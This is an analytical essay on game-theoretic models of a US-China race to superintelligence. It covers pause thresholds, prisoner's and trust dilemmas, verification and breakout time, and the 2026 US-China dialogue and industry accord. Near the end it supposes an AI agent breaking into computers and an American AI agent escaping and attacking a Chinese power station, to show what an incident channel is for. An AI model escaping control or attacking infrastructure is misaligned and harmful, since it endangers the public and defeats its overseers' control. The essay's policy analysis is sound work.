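A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing, because a pause would almost guarantee its defeat. This complicates Amodei's plan to slow down while tightening the controls that hold China back. If the controls worked, the United States could pause more safely, but in this model China would have to fear disaster more before it would agree to pause too.

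The formulas also show how helpful uncertainty about the technology is. If *σ* is 0.2 for two equal states, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### What a pause means in the model

Roussel and colleagues present their results as an argument for a moratorium, but in their model one state still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause. That state wins safely and the other loses, getting nothing if the winner's advantage is 1. Their "pause" therefore resembles a slow, careful race more than an agreement not to build.

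If nobody built superintelligence, each state would keep roughly what it has now. Suppose each state values that outcome at *M*, on a scale where losing is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. Racing alone is worth about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Restraint is then better for any *C* above zero if *M* is 0.8, but only for *C* above about 3.2 if *M* is 0.3.

A state that mainly fears domination should put *M* close to 1, because a world without superintelligence is nearly as safe for it as victory. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are of this kind, so their conclusion may be stronger than this model suggests. A state that wants new medicines, rapid growth or supremacy would put *M* lower.

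The assumption that a mutual pause removes all danger has the opposite effect. If careful development still carried a 5% risk of disaster, and racing gave a correspondingly smaller boost, the threshold for a mutual pause between equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0.

Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. The states choose only once, whereas real governments could pause for a year and then reconsider. The state that loses the race never finishes its own system, though a real one might, and could then lose control of it. Neither state can choose to keep developing AI somewhat more carefully, which is closer to what companies did in 2026. The thresholds therefore show the direction of each factor's effect, but are too precise to use as estimates of what real governments would tolerate.

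### A race in which AGI is certain

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar division from different assumptions. In this RAND paper's model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to succeed gets a payoff of *A*, and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half.

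Despite the paper's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose the country that builds AGI first gets 10, the other gets 2, and a baseline country has a 20% chance of winning against an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, for an average gain of 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers the payoff by 4, both countries can safely keep to the baseline as long as each expects the other to.

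In this model, a country never prefers to hold back alone, however great the harm from racing. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other can't reduce it by holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can hold back alone, because its caution matters if it wins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

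The model also has a version with many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Each country can promise to keep to the baseline unless the other accelerates, and to accelerate permanently if it does. This threat can sustain cooperation even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

To continue the example with a cost of 1, suppose a country earns 1 per round if both keep to the baseline, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. The threat of punishment is enough to keep both countries at the baseline if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%, because a country that accelerates may then win before its rival can punish it.

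Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI still seems distant. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round. If it rises instead, governments may foresee that cooperation will eventually break down and have less reason to start. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

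In all these models, a state should be more willing to hold back if it thinks disaster is worse, the prize is smaller, or its rival is more trustworthy. The models can't determine which game the United States and China are playing, because that depends on how each country's leaders value the outcomes and what they believe about the other side.

### Rulers and citizens may have different payoffs

The models treat each state as a single player, but the people who decide whether to race don't face the same consequences as everyone else. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as one of the costs of winning. Citizens who lose their freedom would bear that cost, but concentrated power could be a benefit to the few people who expect to control the system.

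In Katzke and Futerman's table, citizens might value racing while the rival holds back at 2, because their country would probably lose its democracy. Restraint would then be the better choice for them if they were more than 11% sure that the rival was holding back. A leader who expected to be in charge might value the same outcome at 9, and would need to be more than 50% sure before choosing restraint. A leader who valued it at 12 would race whatever the rival did, even though the country as a whole was in a trust dilemma.

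Personal motives can also be less sinister. The comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that an elderly leader might accept a risk that younger citizens would not, because superintelligence built soon might let the leader escape ageing and death. The reply in the post is that government leaders probably aren't considering this, though company executives might be.

Roussel and colleagues mention party politics, since a president who faces an election within four years may care more about short-term gains than about a distant disaster. Companies face similar pressure from competitors, so an American company might want everyone to slow down but still oppose a treaty it expected its competitors to evade.

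Differences between rulers and citizens can also favour restraint if a ruler fears being overthrown with the help of superintelligence. In either case, each government has to judge the ambitions of the individuals running the other, and published policies are weak evidence of those ambitions.

### Giving a follower a reason to stop

The Subversion outcome matters because China would have to agree to stop while behind the United States. In the example where the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both pause, the follower joins a pause only if disaster would be more than 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, while the leader would pause at a ratio of 1.0.

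The leader could try to deter a follower by promising to resume as soon as it detected a violation, but this works only if the leader can catch up again. The leader could also make losing less harmful. If it reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.5, the follower's threshold would fall from 3.7 to about 1.3. In practice, this could mean sharing the medical and economic benefits of AI, or leaving the follower's nuclear deterrent intact.

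An offer that depends on the winner's future goodwill would only slightly reduce the winner's advantage, so benefits that begin before anyone has superintelligence would be more convincing. A moratorium that really stopped both projects might be more convincing still, because the follower would stay secure without relying on a winner's goodwill.

### Checking whether the other side has stopped

A state that wants to hold back still needs evidence that its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitments from verification. A commitment makes breaking a promise more damaging to a state, for instance by putting its reputation at stake. They doubt that any realistic commitment would be strong enough when a state's survival is at risk. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but helps each side learn what the other is doing.

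In a trust dilemma, inspections do not need to be perfect. Suppose that before inspections, the United States sees a 40% chance that China will keep an agreement. Suppose also that inspectors would find a secret project 70% of the time if one existed, and would never report one that didn't. If they found nothing, the chance that China was complying would rise to 69%. That is enough for a state that needs to be 50% sure of compliance. A state that needed to be 90% sure would require inspectors who could find about 93% of secret projects.

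Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to show whether a state is complying without exposing secrets that would make it vulnerable. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks that a base has no banned missiles may learn which other weapons are there and how to destroy them. If an agreement requires that much access, a state may prefer an arms race.

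The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that matter. The first is whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors need more access if they can't. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The more deeply it is integrated, the more inspectors learn about other things. Arms control is easiest for a technology that has a distinctive military use and is not part of ordinary economic life.

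Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is hard to monitor and widely embedded in the economy, but they think a superintelligence project would be neither. Satellites could see the enormous data centres it would need, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. Countries could limit what inspectors learned by keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supplement the satellites.

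### Whether a superintelligence project looks different

The leading AI companies work in commercial data centres, and the same model may automate both office work and AI research. This weakens their argument, which would be strong if superintelligence required a separate secret facility, as the atomic bomb did.

An agreement would therefore probably need to limit what inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in one place or the computing power used in a training run. It might also restrict how much AI systems contribute to building their successors, but inspectors would need to see inside the companies to check that. Both kinds of limit would affect commercial AI long before anyone could tell that a project had produced superintelligence. Military uses of AI would then be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology would be deeply integrated into both the military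 and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe consider this combination the worst for arms control.

This doesn't rule out verification. Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers are so great that states should accept losing some secrets. Their reply fits their assumption that governments know what superintelligence could do. A government that doubts those dangers would see only the drawbacks of letting Chinese inspectors into its best data centres.

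Technical progress could also make limits obsolete. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many small sites, or with much less computing power. A government could hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could verify limits on superintelligence or would accept the monitoring involved.

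### Detecting a violation in time

Discovering a violation helps only if the other state still has time to respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who doubts there would be time because he thinks "breakout", a sudden dash to superintelligence, would be too easy. He adds that climate treaties, which he considers much easier than an agreement on AI, have not gone well.

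This objection is weaker if the agreement stops development earlier. If a country could go from the permitted limit to superintelligence in three months, and its rival needed two months to notice, the rival would have one month to catch up. If the limit were low enough that getting to superintelligence took 18 months, the rival would have 16. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement used the same reasoning when they aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

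A low limit is safer, but countries would have to give up more of the economic benefits of AI. It would also be harder to agree on once companies had built systems close to the danger point. Advances in algorithms would keep shortening the breakout time, so the two sides would need to tighten the limit every few years.

Some advocates of a ban want to enforce it with military strikes. Katzke and Futerman cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think rational states would rarely need such threats, since no state in a trust dilemma wants to be the first to race. The fear of starting a war might be enough to deter them. They also suggest that two governments known to be rational could trust each other with little verification.

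The history of biological weapons is a warning against assuming that both rivals prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, as an example of rivals accepting restraint because they recognised a common danger. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which caused the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The United States, which had already ended its own offensive programme, wanted mutual restraint, while the Soviet Union either preferred to race alone or did not believe that the United States had stopped.

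Rendall and colleagues think the two countries might collaborate on safety research even if they can't agree on limits. The research would raise the chance that whichever country finished first knew how to control its system. Neither would need to trust the other to stop. But safety research wouldn't make the loser more secure, and some of it could also help a rival build more capable models.

### The agreements of September 2026

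The United States and China took a first step in late September 2026, when President Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that China's calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

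Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it respected the American wording.

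InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that when the channel was announced, it had no starting date, and the US and Chinese governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described which incidents the channel might cover and what it would need. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting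 nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A channel like this could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as sabotage. This would work only if Beijing believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one.

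The channel could encourage restraint indirectly by persuading both governments that the dangers are real, but it does nothing directly to stop either country from racing. In every model, restraint becomes easier as the perceived harm from a disaster increases, and Abraham and colleagues stress that the two sides need a common assessment of the risks. The reporting rules that Triolo describes would also tell each government more about its own companies, which it would need to know before it could promise anything about them.

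On 29 September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

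Auditors could eventually help with verification, since they would know what the companies were training and how they tested it. For now they would report to American companies under a voluntary scheme, so China has no reason to rely on them. The accord could ease competition among American companies more than competition with China, but only if the companies keep to it.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the new dialogue. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. Sharing test methods would give both sides a common way to measure danger, which they would need for any later limits. It would not require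 them to reveal their most capable models or to slow down.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be about as much as the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead. In a negotiation over limits, a government that refused to share its lead would have little to offer a country that is behind in return for stopping.

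The Cold War is a mixed precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Their first agreement to limit long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had several times as many nuclear weapons as in 1963. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so they could check the limits without inspectors. Governments don't yet have an equally simple way to check what is happening in a data centre.
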